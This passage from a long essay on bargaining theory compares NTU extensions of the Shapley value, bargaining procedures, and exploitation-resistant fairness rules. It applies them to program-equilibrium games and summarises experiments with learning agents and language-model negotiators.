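John Harsanyi had his own extension of the Shapley value, which he published in 1963, before Shapley's. It also uses weights, but it doesn't let the members of a small coalition pay each other. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, describes it in terms of dividends. Each coalition pays the same weighted dividend to all its members, and a player's payoff is the sum of the dividends from every coalition they belong to. The calculation starts with the smallest coalitions and works up. In Roth's game, with equal weights, it goes like this:

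1. A player alone can secure nothing, so the single-player dividends are 0.
2. Players 1 and 2 can get 1/2 each, so their pair pays a dividend of 1/2.
3. Players 1 and 3 must gain equally, and player 1 can't get more than 1/4. Their pair therefore pays 1/4 each, as if player 3 threw the other half unit away. The pair of players 2 and 3 does the same.
4. So far, players 1 and 2 have each been promised 3/4 and player 3 has been promised 1/2. That adds up to 2, but the whole group can only get 1. Everyone gives back 1/3.

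Players 1 and 2 get 5/12 each and player 3 gets 1/6. The programs can reach this split by pairing players 1 and 2 seven times in nine and choosing one of the other pairs the rest of the time.

The final outcome must also maximise the group's total under these weights, so that the rate at which players compare their gains is the rate at which they can trade them along the frontier. Equal weights meet this condition in Roth's game because all three rows of the table add up to 1. For Alice and Bob, the rate that meets it is three to one, where equal gains and Nash's rule gave the same outcome. The condition also makes units irrelevant, because the weights adjust to any rescaling.

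For a general p, the Harsanyi value gives players 1 and 2 a payoff of 1/2 − p/3 each and player 3 a payoff of 2p/3. Player 3 gets almost nothing when they have almost nothing to offer, and close to a third when they are nearly as good a partner as players 1 and 2. Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, calculated the Harsanyi solutions for Roth's examples and for similar ones by Wayne Shafer, and concluded that the difficulties "disappear".

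It may be more accurate to say that Harsanyi's approach shrinks the problem. Roth had criticised it as well as Shapley's, and under it players 1 and 2 can still each gain 1/12 by leaving together, compared with 1/6 under the equal split. They have less reason to leave, but if they lose nothing by switching, they will do so in both cases.

### Maschler and Owen's order of arrival

Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen proposed a third extension, the consistent value, around 1990. It returns to the idea of players arriving one at a time. Ju and Vidal-Puga explain in *Decentralized multilateral bargaining* that, where Shapley's method uses one set of exchange rates for every coalition, the consistent value gives each coalition its own rates, which come from the slope of that coalition's frontier.

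We again start with pairs. Two players on their own reach the Nash solution, so each pair in Roth's game gets the payoffs in its row of the table. For the full group, we imagine each player in turn arriving last. The other two keep what they had as a pair, and the last player gets whatever is left.

| Last to arrive | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
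| Player 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Player 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1/4** | **1/4** | **1/2** |

Player 3 now gets more than anyone else. The average is what the players would get if each pair formed a third of the time, so the rule treats the pair that two players most want as no more likely than the pairs they would both rather avoid. Perplexed's doubt about weighting all coalitions equally applies fully here.

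This gets worse as p shrinks. Player 3's payoff is 2(1 − p)/3, which approaches 2/3 as p approaches zero, although player 3 then has nothing to offer anyone. By Roth's standard, the consistent value does worse in this game than the value he was criticising. But the consistent value does fit one version of Aumann's story, in which the players meet in random pairs and accept whatever deal is available.

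### Coffee, water and sugar

Harsanyi's value looks best of the three values in Roth's game, but one game is weak evidence. Hart (2004), in *A Comparison of Non-Transferable Utility Values*, compared all three in a simple example, and Ju and Vidal-Puga use an example about coffee.

Player 1 has coffee beans, player 2 has water and player 3 has sugar. If they all cooperate, they can divide a payoff of 1 in any way they like. Players 1 and 2 can make coffee without the sugar, but player 1 then enjoys each cup only half as much. They could give the whole pot to player 2, for payoffs of 0 and 1, or to player 1, for payoffs of 1/2 and 0, or choose any split in between. No other pair can make coffee.

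| Value | Player 1 (beans) | Player 2 (water) | Player 3 (sugar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley NTU | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Harsanyi | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| Maschler–Owen | 5/12 | 1/2 | 1/12 |

Under Shapley's method, players 1 and 2 can already reach a total of 1 without sugar by giving player 2 the whole pot, and player 2 can then make an imaginary payment to player 1. The sugar seems to add nothing, so player 3, who owns it, gets nothing. But without sugar, the most that players 1 and 2 could both have is 1/3, and they need player 3's help to get 1/2 each.

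Harsanyi's rule starts from 1/3 each for players 1 and 2 and divides the remaining third equally among all three players. Maschler and Owen's rule starts from the pair's Nash solution, which gives 1/4 to player 1 and 1/2 to player 2 because the pair's frontier without sugar favors player 2. Player 2 keeps some of that advantage in the final division, and this isn't obviously wrong.

In this game, no group can gain by leaving under any of the three values, so programs could enforce any of them. In Roth's game, players 1 and 2 could gain by abandoning any of them. In both games, then, enforceability gives no reason to prefer one value over another.

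### Kalai and Samet's fixed weights

Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet studied a fourth rule in 1985. It assigns dividends as Harsanyi's does, but it uses weights fixed in advance for all games and doesn't require the final outcome to maximise a weighted total of utilities. With two players, it is Kalai's proportional rule. With equal weights, all members of a coalition gain the same amount from belonging to it.

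Equal weights happen to be the right ones for Harsanyi's value in both Roth's game and the coffee game, so it agrees with Kalai and Samet's rule there. The two rules give different results once we change units. If we double player 3's payoffs in Roth's game but keep the weights equal, Kalai and Samet's rule gives 0.45 each to players 1 and 2 and 0.2 to player 3. That 0.2 is 0.1 in the old units, well below the original 1/6.

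Kalai and Samet accept this dependence on units to get monotonicity for coalitions, which means that if a coalition gains new options and nothing else changes, none of its members ends up with less. The other three values lack this property because they reduce to Nash's rule with two players, and Nash's rule fails even a weaker condition.

### Why the easy cases don't help

A natural way to test a general rule is to apply it to cases where people already agree on the answer. McLean (2002), in *Values of non-transferable utility games*, counts a rule as an NTU value only if it coincides with the Shapley value when players can transfer utility. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, lists two further minimal requirements. The rule should give the Nash solution for two players, and rescaling one player's utility should rescale only that player's payoff.

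| Value | With transfers | Two players | Roth's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley NTU | Shapley value | Nash | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Harsanyi | Shapley value | Nash | (5/12, 5/12, 1/6) |
| Maschler–Owen | Shapley value | Nash | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) |
| Kalai–Samet, equal weights | Shapley value | Equal gains | (5/12, 5/12, 1/6) |

The first three values pass all these tests, but the payoffs they give player 3 in Roth's game range from a sixth to a half. Kalai and Samet's rule matches the Shapley value if its weights agree with the rate of transfer, but it fails the other two tests. Someone who wants to compare well-being across players would consider those failures a strength.

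Aumann found a set of axioms for Shapley's value in 1985, and Hart found one for Harsanyi's in the same year. Hart points out that the two lists are formally identical. The rule must always give at least one solution, which must be efficient and must not depend on the units used to measure utility. The rule must also satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. In games where the members of one particular coalition share a fixed sum and nobody else matters, they must split it equally. Finally, when two games are added together, the sum of their solutions must be a solution of the combined game if it is efficient there.

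Aumann derived Shapley's value by applying the axioms to one list of payoffs, for the full group. Hart derived Harsanyi's value by applying them to a longer list that also gives the payoffs each smaller coalition would get if it formed. So intermediate coalitions matter as much as the full group in Harsanyi's value, while Shapley's depends mostly on the full group. Hart therefore conjectured that Shapley's value may be better suited to games with very many players.

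When there are only a handful of programs, the longer list seems more natural. A program that checks for copies already needs a plan for every coalition of programs that might match, including the case where players 1 and 3 match and player 2 doesn't. That is a reason to care about what the smaller coalitions would get, although it doesn't settle whether their members should gain equally.

### Letting the bargaining decide

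Harsanyi advised studying the moves that players make when they bargain. The best-known success of this approach is Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of two players who take turns making offers. We can use a version in which each refusal carries a 10% risk that talks collapse, which would leave Alice and Bob with mutual defection at (2, 2).

When it is Alice's turn, she offers Bob just enough to make him indifferent between accepting and waiting to make his own offer, and Bob does the same for her. Each player's gain from accepting must therefore be 90% of the gain from their own offer. The only pair of offers that meets this condition is (3.23, 5.32) from Alice and (3.11, 5.68) from Bob, and the other player accepts at once. As the risk of collapse falls towards zero, both offers approach the Nash solution, (3.17, 5.5), even if neither player knows Nash's axioms.

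Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell extended the idea to any number of players in *Bargaining and value* (1996). In each round, a randomly chosen player proposes an outcome, which takes effect only if everyone still in the talks accepts it. If anyone refuses, there is a small probability that the proposer drops out for good and the others continue. Otherwise, the whole group tries again with a new randomly chosen proposer.

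According to the summary in Calvo and Gutiérrez-López (2021), the players' payoffs approach the Shapley value as the risk of breakdown vanishes, if utility is transferable. They approach the Nash solution when nobody gains unless everyone agrees, and Maschler and Owen's value in general games without transfers.

This explains why player 3 does so well under that value in Roth's game. If talks break down after player 1 makes a proposal, player 1 drops out, leaving players 2 and 3 to bargain with each other, and player 3 gets 3/4. Player 3 gets the same amount if player 2 drops out. Breakdown therefore threatens player 3 only when player 3 is the proposer, so they can bargain hard the rest of the time. Players 1 and 2 can't make a separate deal at the start, because the procedure lets them form a pair only after player 3 has dropped out.

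Hart and Mas-Colell also proved that any procedure in a certain class that leads to the Shapley value when players have money must lead to Maschler and Owen's value when they don't. If that class had contained every sensible procedure, the contest would have been over. But Ju and Vidal-Puga designed one that leads to Shapley's NTU value instead. It works in four steps:

1. The players speak in a random order. The first proposes a complete rule, which specifies what the members of every possible coalition would get.
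2. Each later player either joins an existing coalition and accepts its rule or proposes a new rule to everyone. A coalition adopts the new rule only if all its members agree.
3. If the players all end up in one coalition, they carry out its rule.
4. If they don't, they usually start again in a new random order. Occasionally the talks end there, and each coalition gets what its own rule assigns to it.

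As the chance of the procedure ending early goes to zero, the average payoffs approach a Shapley NTU value. No player drops out, unlike in Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure. Ju and Vidal-Puga list a similar procedure for Harsanyi's value as an open question, so Harsanyi's value, which looks best in Roth's game, is the one without a known procedure of this kind.

It would be rash to hold that against it. The two procedures produce different values because they differ in what happens after a refusal. Both also make it hard for a pair to leave with its payoff while the third player is still negotiating. The open negotiation that Moldovanu studied doesn't have this obstacle, since anyone who rejects a proposal makes the next one and can address it to a single partner. If player 3 approached player 1, player 1 would refuse and propose a partnership to player 2, who can't do better than accept. Players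 1 and 2 would get 1/2 each, as Roth expected.

Newer work keeps widening the choice. *Bidding with Coalitional Externalities* (Ju and Wettstein, 2025) gives a bargaining approach to four established solutions for games in which a coalition's earnings depend on how the outsiders group themselves. Such results help people who already have a bargaining procedure and want to know what outcome it produces. Program authors in Roth's game have no such procedure, since their programs only name partners. An author who proposed Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure would be proposing to give player 3 half of everything.

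### Diffractor's virtual currency

In 2022, before proposing the ROSE value, Diffractor argued that Harsanyi's approach is the general one. The argument starts with the coco value, for which players without money can invent a currency at any point on the frontier. If Alice must give up one unit of utility for Bob to gain three, they can issue tokens that buy small moves along the frontier in either direction, with each of her units costing three times as many tokens as each of his.

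The players then convert all their payoffs into tokens, compute the coco value and convert back. At most points on the frontier, this requires one player to pay the other, and the result is often impossible to reach. A player who does badly at the chosen point tends to have units of utility worth few tokens each, so even a small payment would give that player an enormous gain. Diffractor looked for a point where the coco value requires no payment, since the tokens don't exist and the players can't carry out any other result. For the two hot-dog sellers, that point is the outcome of Nash's threat game.

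For larger groups, Diffractor imagined a fight between each coalition and everyone outside it, with each side trying to maximise its own tokens minus the other side's. The players then divide the proceeds by a version of the Shapley formula. Diffractor found that Harsanyi had described the same solution in 1963, when he was trying to extend Nash's rule to games with no fixed disagreement point. In Harsanyi's account, opposing coalitions choose threats to improve their final shares, and the members of each coalition split their gains by Nash's rule. Any member would choose the same threat for the coalition, even if they cared only about their own final payoff.

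It is impressive that two such different routes lead to the same solution. Diffractor's other argument was that this solution has the Nash solution, the coco value and a form of the Shapley value as special cases. That is a good reason to take it seriously, but the values proposed by Shapley and by Maschler and Owen also give the Nash solution and the Shapley value in the standard cases. Anyone could build threats into those values too, by changing how a coalition's strength is measured. So the unification doesn't favor Harsanyi's value over its rivals.

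There is also a problem with the conditions that Diffractor wrote down, which are stricter than Hart's. One set of weights has to make every coalition maximise its weighted total, not only the full group, while the members of each coalition still gain equally in weighted terms. In Roth's game, no weights do this:

- Players 1 and 3 maximise their total by taking 1/4 and 3/4. These are equal gains only if player 3's units count a third as much as player 1's, and the same goes for players 2 and 3.
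- At those weights, the full group's largest total comes from pairing players 1 and 2, so player 3 must get nothing.
- But the formula for dividing the proceeds still awards player 3 a positive share.

Under Hart's definition, smaller coalitions only have to be efficient, so player 3 can throw payoff away in step 3 of the dividend calculation. Roth's game has a solution under this definition but not under the stricter one. The two definitions coincide when players can transfer utility, which may be why the difference is easy to miss.

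Diffractor relied on Harsanyi's proof that a solution exists. The proof assumes, among other things, that the frontier has no sharp corners. Harsanyi remarked that games with more than two players may have several solutions. Diffractor looked for an example but found none, so it is unclear how often two programs that both use Harsanyi's solution would aim for different outcomes.

Diffractor's main worry was that this rule, like the coco value, rewards players for preparing nastier threats. One reader doubted that this was a flaw. The reader thought people recoil from such threats partly out of empathy, which their utilities should already include, and partly because they imagine all their existing agreements dissolving. Nobody wants that to happen, but the rule could still be right about what would follow if it did. In Roth's game, a player who is left out can't do anything to the pair that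 left, so the dispute over threats makes no difference.

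## A four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that disagree about fairness

Two authors who can't talk beforehand may well choose different fairness rules. If each program accepts only outcomes that are fair under its own author's rule, both players end up at the disagreement point. In his 2013 LessWrong post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky asked how much such programs could still gain. A program flexible enough to make a deal with an opponent whose author sincerely disagrees about fairness may also give in to one whose author only pretends to disagree.

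His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that two players, here called Clara and Dan, play four times. Their programs can read each other's code. Each payoff pair lists Clara's payoff first.

| | Dan cooperates | Dan defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Clara cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Clara defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Over four rounds, constant defection gives (8, 8) and constant cooperation gives (12, 12). Constant cooperation is on the Pareto frontier, but so are many other outcomes. If Clara's program always cooperates and Dan's defects in one round out of four, they get (9, 14).

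### The cost of accepting every efficient deal

Suppose Clara's program accepts any outcome on the frontier that gives her more than 8. Dan can then exploit it, as Bob could exploit a program of Alice's that only maximised her payoff. Dan's program cooperates in three rounds if Clara's cooperates in all four, and otherwise always defects, so hers accepts (9, 14). Nobody who reads her code has a reason to offer her (12, 12). If Dan's program randomised how often it defects, he could push her payoff almost down to 8 and get nearly 14.67 himself.

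Yudkowsky calls a program exploitable, relative to some fair outcome, if it accepts deals that give its author less than that outcome and the other side more. Clara could avoid being exploitable by refusing everything except (12, 12), but then both players would lose the whole gain from cooperating over even the smallest honest disagreement about what is fair.

### Accepting less if the other side also gets less

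Now suppose Clara thinks (12, 12) is fair and Dan thinks (11, 13) is. (In this game Dan can get at most 12.67 when Clara gets 11, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Yudkowsky's rule is to accept less than your fair share only if the other side also gets less than you consider fair for them.

Clara's program must refuse (11, 13), because it gives Dan more than 12. But both programs can accept (10, 11), which gives each player 2 less than is fair by their own standard and 1 less than is fair by the other's. Both still do better than at (8, 8). Dan has no reason to invent a disagreement, because he would have gotten 12 by agreeing with Clara.

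To find such a deal, each program can work down a list that starts at its author's fair outcome and gets worse for both players at every step. Yudkowsky's sample list begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), so the author gives up two units for every unit the other side loses. If Clara and Dan both use that ratio, their lists meet at exactly (10, 11):

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
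| **Clara's list** | 12, 12 | 11, 11.5 | 10, 11 |
| **Dan's list** | 11, 13 | 10.5, 12 | 10, 11 |

For each unit the author gives up, the other side loses half a unit as a penalty. If the penalty were three quarters of a unit, the lists would meet at (8, 9), and Clara would gain nothing by cooperating.

Yudkowsky adds that the author must account for what the other side can get elsewhere. If you sell someone half the paperclips they wanted at an unfairly low price, and they can buy the other half from another seller on the same terms, they lose nothing by insisting on that price.

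### Armstrong's alternative

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each player what the other considers fair for them. Dan thinks Clara should get 11 and Clara thinks Dan should get 12, so the outcome is (11, 12). Both prefer this to (10, 11), and neither can get more unless the other accepts a deal they consider too generous.

A result in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) helps explain why (11, 12) is hard to beat. Suppose Dan's program is in equilibrium with some partner program when they play the outcome Dan considers fair, which gives the partner 11. If Clara's program could get more than 11 against Dan's, the partner's author would gain by switching to Clara's program, so the pair wouldn't have been in equilibrium. By the same argument, Dan's program can't get more than 12 against Clara's. A program that does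 better than this against programs with a different standard of fairness must be exploitable by some program.

But Dan's payoff under Armstrong's rule doesn't depend on what he considers fair for Clara. If he declares that (9, 14) is fair, he still gets 12, while her payoff falls from 11 to 9. One commenter objected that this lets each side punish the other without lowering its own payoff. When a player is indifferent between two outcomes, a little malice or a small error can decide which one happens. The commenter called agents "pirates" if they break such ties in the way that hurts the other side most.

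Even a small penalty gives Dan a reason not to do this. If each program takes a tenth of a unit from the other side for every unit its author gives up, his original claim leads to about (10.89, 11.89). Declaring (9, 14) instead would lower his payoff to 11.68. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches Armstrong's, so the two proposals differ mainly in how much utility they sacrifice to discourage the other side from misstating what it considers fair.

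Armstrong agreed that his rule leaves room for blackmail while the players are still negotiating over what is fair. He replied that every system has this weakness, even a coin toss for who dictates the outcome, because a player can always promise to be a kinder dictator in return for the same promise. Another commenter argued that if a program's code visibly rules out giving in to blackmail, the best penalty is zero.

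Yudkowsky was thinking about a population of programs. Suppose most are firm and insist on (12, 12), but a few are soft and accept (9, 14). Under Armstrong's rule, an author whose program demands (9, 14) gets 14 from the soft programs and still gets 12 from the firm ones, so the demand raises the author's average score if even one program is soft. But once every program makes such demands, any two that meet get only 9 each. With a penalty of a tenth, the demand helps only if more than about 14% of the population is soft. With a penalty of a half, the demanding program gets no deal with the firm ones, and the demand helps only if more than two thirds are soft. So an author who expects many soft opponents needs a harsher penalty, even though the program then loses more in honest disagreements.

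One commenter proposed avoiding the waste by adding a third player. When two players disagree, each gets what the other considers fair for them, and the third player collects whatever is left. This seems sensible for money, provided nobody can secretly bribe anyone. But in Clara and Dan's game there is nothing to hand over, because the gap between (11, 12) and the frontier consists of rounds in which somebody defected, which are of no use to a third player.

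### Refusing at random

In some negotiations a program can only accept or refuse an offer. In the ultimatum game, the standard example, a proposer offers a division of $10, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who thinks $5 is fair could refuse every smaller offer, but then both would get nothing if an honest proposer thought $4.99 was fair and offered that.

The alternative is to refuse unfair offers only some of the time. If the proposer offers $4, they stand to keep $6. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer averages just under $5 and would have done better to offer $5. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an entry on a site for explanations of mathematics and decision theory, gives a formula that Yudkowsky suggested. An offer of q dollars below 5 gets accepted with probability (5/(10 − q))^1.01, which works out as follows:

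| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

The exponent of 1.01 makes the proposer's average fall slightly as the offers get worse. With an exponent of 1, every offer up to $5 would earn the proposer the same. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post suggested that version for the four-round game, with Clara accepting (11, 13) 80% of the time and otherwise defecting throughout. Dan then averages exactly 12 and Clara 10.4. In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Mikhail Samin (2024) points out that this doesn't quite work, because it leaves Dan indifferent between the unfair demand and the fair deal.

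The same calculation works in other games. Let F be what you consider fair for the other side, O what they would get from their own demand, and d what they get if you refuse. You accept with a probability slightly below (F − d)/(O − d). The more a refusal hurts the other side, the less often you need to refuse. In Samin's version of Chicken, the fair payoff is 2, a driver who makes the other swerve gets 5, and a driver who crashes gets −100. If you swerve 97% of the time, the aggressive driver averages 1.85.

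A program that refuses at random can also deal with the program that always asks for $9 out of $10, which defeated the maximiser in Slepnev's division game. The refusing program asks for $1 slightly less than five times in nine, and otherwise asks for too much, so both get nothing. The stubborn program then averages just under $5, less than it would get from an even split, so nobody gains by writing it. The refusing program averages only about 55 cents, less than the dollar it would get by always giving way.

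A reader of Samin's piece had thought of another safe strategy, accepting each offer with a probability equal to the share offered. The proposer again does best by offering half. But the responder accepts even a fair offer only half the time, so this strategy wastes far more than necessary.

People don't follow Yudkowsky's formula closely. In one experiment that Arbital describes, responders accepted $5 in 96% of cases, $4 in 79%, $3 in 45% and $1 in 20%. Offering $4 therefore earned proposers $4.74 on average, barely less than the $4.80 from offering $5, while offering $1 earned $1.80. Responders who did well on a test of careful reasoning accepted $4 so often that offering it paid better than offering $5.

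Arbital suggests that people may refuse low offers so often because some responders are too soft. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 70%, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average. If more than one responder in 14 accepts it with probability 90%, the proposer does better by offering everyone $3 than by offering $5. The other responders then have to be harsher to compensate. That would be a good reason for harshness, though anger alone would explain the figures about as well.

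### Second offers and stubborn proposers

The formula assumes that the offer is final. If the proposer can try again, they can start with a very low offer and improve it a little after each refusal. The responder might accept any of these offers, and none gives them more than a fair share. Even if the responder accepts nothing below $5 after refusing once, a proposer who offers $1 and then $5 averages about $7.20.

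Samin advises turning down all early offers, explaining the policy, and randomising only over the last offer. Another reader pointed out that people sometimes have honest reasons to return with a better offer, such as an alternative that turned out worse than expected. A responder can't always distinguish this from a tactic. The problem is smaller when both authors submit a program once and can't change it, because the responder's program can read the proposer's program to see what it would offer next.

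A more serious objection is that the proposer can also try to commit first, as in the race that worried Dai. Samin thinks threatening an agent that reasons well about this kind of game is never a good idea. A reader replied that both sides face much the same choice, so something else has to break the tie, such as cooperation among the potential victims. Random refusal makes the race much less destructive, though, because a responder still accepts a fixed low offer more than half the time.

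Arbital acknowledges that nobody has derived the policy from a full theory of rational choice. The argument for the policy is based on the incentives it creates, which depend on other authors expecting the policy to be used.

### Garrabrant's fair sets

In a 2017 post in the series *Cooperative Oracles*, Scott Garrabrant, working with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, turned Yudkowsky's idea into a theorem for any number of players. Each player has a utility function and a fair set, which contains the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. An outcome lists the probability that each player takes each action, and the players randomise independently. A player may consider it fair to exploit others.

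The main condition on a fair set is that, whatever the others do, the player has at least one response they would consider free of exploitation. More exactly, some function must assign to every outcome r a non-empty, convex set of acceptable strategies for the player. Convex means that any mixture of two acceptable strategies is also acceptable. The assigned set also can't change abruptly as r changes. The fair set then consists of every outcome r in which the player's strategy is in the set assigned to r.

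The procedure is to keep only the outcomes that are in every player's fair set and choose one that is Pareto optimal among them. The proof that this is always possible has two steps:

1. Combine the players' functions into one that assigns to each outcome a set of acceptable strategies for everyone. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which also gives a short proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, guarantees an outcome that belongs to its own assigned set. That outcome is in every fair set.
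2. The outcomes with this property form a closed and bounded set, so player 1's utility has a maximum on it. Among the outcomes that reach this maximum, choose those that are best for player 2, and so on. The result is Pareto optimal among the mutually fair outcomes.

Garrabrant's examples use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2. If each player objects only when the other gets more, they must cooperate equally often. The best such outcome is full cooperation, which gives each player 1.

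In the next example, each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. If it gets less than 1.1, it wants the other to fall short of 0.8 by at least a tenth as much. The best outcome that both consider fair is for each to cooperate with probability 23/30 and get about 0.77. Armstrong's rule would give each 0.8, so most of the loss comes from the disagreement rather than the penalty.

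The theorem doesn't guarantee a single outcome. Suppose player 1 objects only to getting less than player 2, and player 2 considers an outcome fair whenever player 2 always cooperates. Player 1 can then cooperate with any probability. All these outcomes are Pareto optimal, and Garrabrant's procedure chooses among them arbitrarily.

A follow-up in the *Cooperative Oracles* series shows that a similar problem arises when the first example gains a third player who has no actions and wants the other two to do as badly as possible. Every outcome is then Pareto optimal, because no change can help one player without hurting another. The procedure may therefore choose any outcome in which the first two players cooperate equally often, including mutual defection. Garrabrant revised the definition to handle players who have preferences but no control.

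### Each author needs a fairness rule first

Yudkowsky assumed that each player already had what he called a "magical" definition of fairness. He hoped that knowing how to use such a definition safely would help people find one. A programmer still has to choose a definition, such as the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or proportional rule.

Alice and Bob play an unequal Prisoner's Dilemma that gives (2, 2) if talks fail. If Alice's author uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives (3.4, 4.8), and Bob's uses the tangent rule, which gives (3, 6), they get (3, 4.8) under Armstrong's rule. Their programs can reach that outcome without shared random numbers if Alice's cooperates about 74% of the time and Bob's about 83%. Nash's outcome, (3.17, 5.5), would be better for both, but each refuses it because it gives the other too much by their own standard.

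If Bob's program makes a final demand for (3, 6) instead, Alice's accepts just under 70% of the time, and they average about (2.7, 4.8). Doubling Bob's utility numbers wouldn't change this probability, because the formula divides one of his gains by another. But a penalty of half a unit for each unit lost depends on the units, so anyone who uses one needs an exchange rate or has to state the penalty as a share of each player's gains.

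Authors can also disagree because each thinks the other deserves more. This would happen if Alice's author used the tangent rule and Bob's used Kalai–Smorodinsky. Armstrong's rule would then require (3.4, 6), which is not achievable. Both would accept any point on the frontier between their two fair outcomes, but they would need another way to pick one. All these rules require the programs to know each other's payoffs. Authors who don't have a fairness rule need a different kind of guarantee.

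### Tests on learning agents and language models

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when agents learn different ideas of fairness separately and then meet. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. Some agents had a welfare function instead of a fairness rule. A welfare function is a formula that ranks outcomes by how good they are for the players together.

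One of their games resembles Ann and Ben's choice of cinema. The players get (4, 1) if they both choose the first option, (2, 2) if they both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. A respectable principle supports each of three outcomes: (4, 1) has the largest total, (2, 2) is best for the worse-off player, and a fair coin between the two, which gives (3, 1.5) on average, has the largest product.

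The agents played this game repeatedly, as well as a more complicated one in which they moved around a grid collecting coins. They could collect some coins only by acting together, and these coins benefited one agent more than the other. An agent that cared about inequality would sometimes let the disadvantaged agent take other coins alone.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and another game with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated when they met. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse if trained with the same welfare function and much worse if trained with different ones. In the coin game, some agents punished the other for following a different welfare function, as if it had cheated.

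Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could switch between two welfare functions, one for the total payoff and one that also penalised inequality. These agents checked whether the other was following a different welfare function before they treated its behaviour as cheating. On a scale where 0 means that cooperation failed and 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the functions, the coin game gave these scores:

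| | Player 2: total | Player 2: equality | Player 2: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Player 1: equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Player 1: either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score rises from 0.12 to 0.91 if player 1 becomes flexible, and to 0.69 if player 2 does. If the players swap functions, the score is 0.92, presumably because each then follows the function that favours the other player. So disagreement leads to a low score only when each side wants more than the other will give.

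Flexible agents were also exploitable, because an agent willing to follow either function ends up following whichever one a stubborn opponent insists on. Stastny and colleagues didn't build in anything like Yudkowsky's penalty, so their agents had to choose between the two problems that his rule tries to balance. The agents were small networks with hand-written switching rules, so the experiments are better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it would arise today.

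More recent experiments with language models mostly measure how well the models bargain, without giving them conflicting fairness rules. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and agents that calculated the best offer statistically. The language models were cautious and accepted most offers, whereas people made concessions for reasons of fairness. By Yudkowsky's standard, a negotiator that accepts most offers is easy to exploit. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that models reached agreements easily across 160 buying and selling tasks, but the agreements were often wasteful or lopsided.

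In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told models what their negotiating partners valued. The models represented these preferences accurately in their reasoning, but the final deals depended heavily on the opening offers, and the better-informed side didn't reliably gain. The problem therefore doesn't seem to be a poor understanding of the other side. A rule such as Yudkowsky's would at least tie the response to something other than the opening offer.

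Models may also disagree about fairness less than separately trained agents do. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites Bhattacharya and colleagues' finding that fairness in language-model bargaining comes from pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Models that learn from similar text could pick up similar ideas of a fair split, which would help them match. But the same paper cites work by Mouri Zadeh Khaki and Choi that links unfair behaviour to prompts telling a model to maximise its reward aggressively. An author who wants a larger share can write such a prompt, so the other author would still need a policy for unfair offers.

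## Two programs with incompatible demands and the option to renegotiate

Clara and Dan each had a view of what was fair and a plan for meeting someone who disagreed. Many authors would have neither. They would decide how much to ask for and write a program that insists on it. Suppose Emma and Felix each send a program that makes either a high or a low demand, with Emma's payoff first:

| | Felix demands high | Felix demands low |
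|---|---|---|
| **Emma demands high** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Emma demands low** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

The game is symmetric, so the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules all select a coin toss between (4, 1) and (1, 4), which gives each player 2.5 on average. Programs could enforce the coin toss with a copy check. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that players may not see such a deal as a gain. If Emma expects Felix to give way, she expects 4 without the deal and only 2.5 with it. Felix may expect 4 as well. Folk theorems don't help, because they don't determine what would have happened without a deal.

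Emma and Felix can both have good reasons to insist on the high demand. Suppose Emma thinks that Felix's program will probably demand low against any program that always demands high, and demand high against everything else. Her best choice is then a program that always demands high. If Felix believes the same about her, he submits the same kind of program, and both get 0. Neither has to be very confident that the other will demand low, because a fixed high demand does better than a fixed low one whenever the chance of that is more than one in three.

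Both programs work correctly and hold to the demands their authors chose, but together they produce the cell of the payoff table that is worse for both players than any other.

### Changes that are safe however the players would have played

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the programs play that leaves every player at least as well off, no matter how they would have played without it, and leaves someone better off in at least one case. Switching to the coin toss doesn't qualify, because it would leave Emma 1.5 worse off if the programs would otherwise have reached (4, 1).

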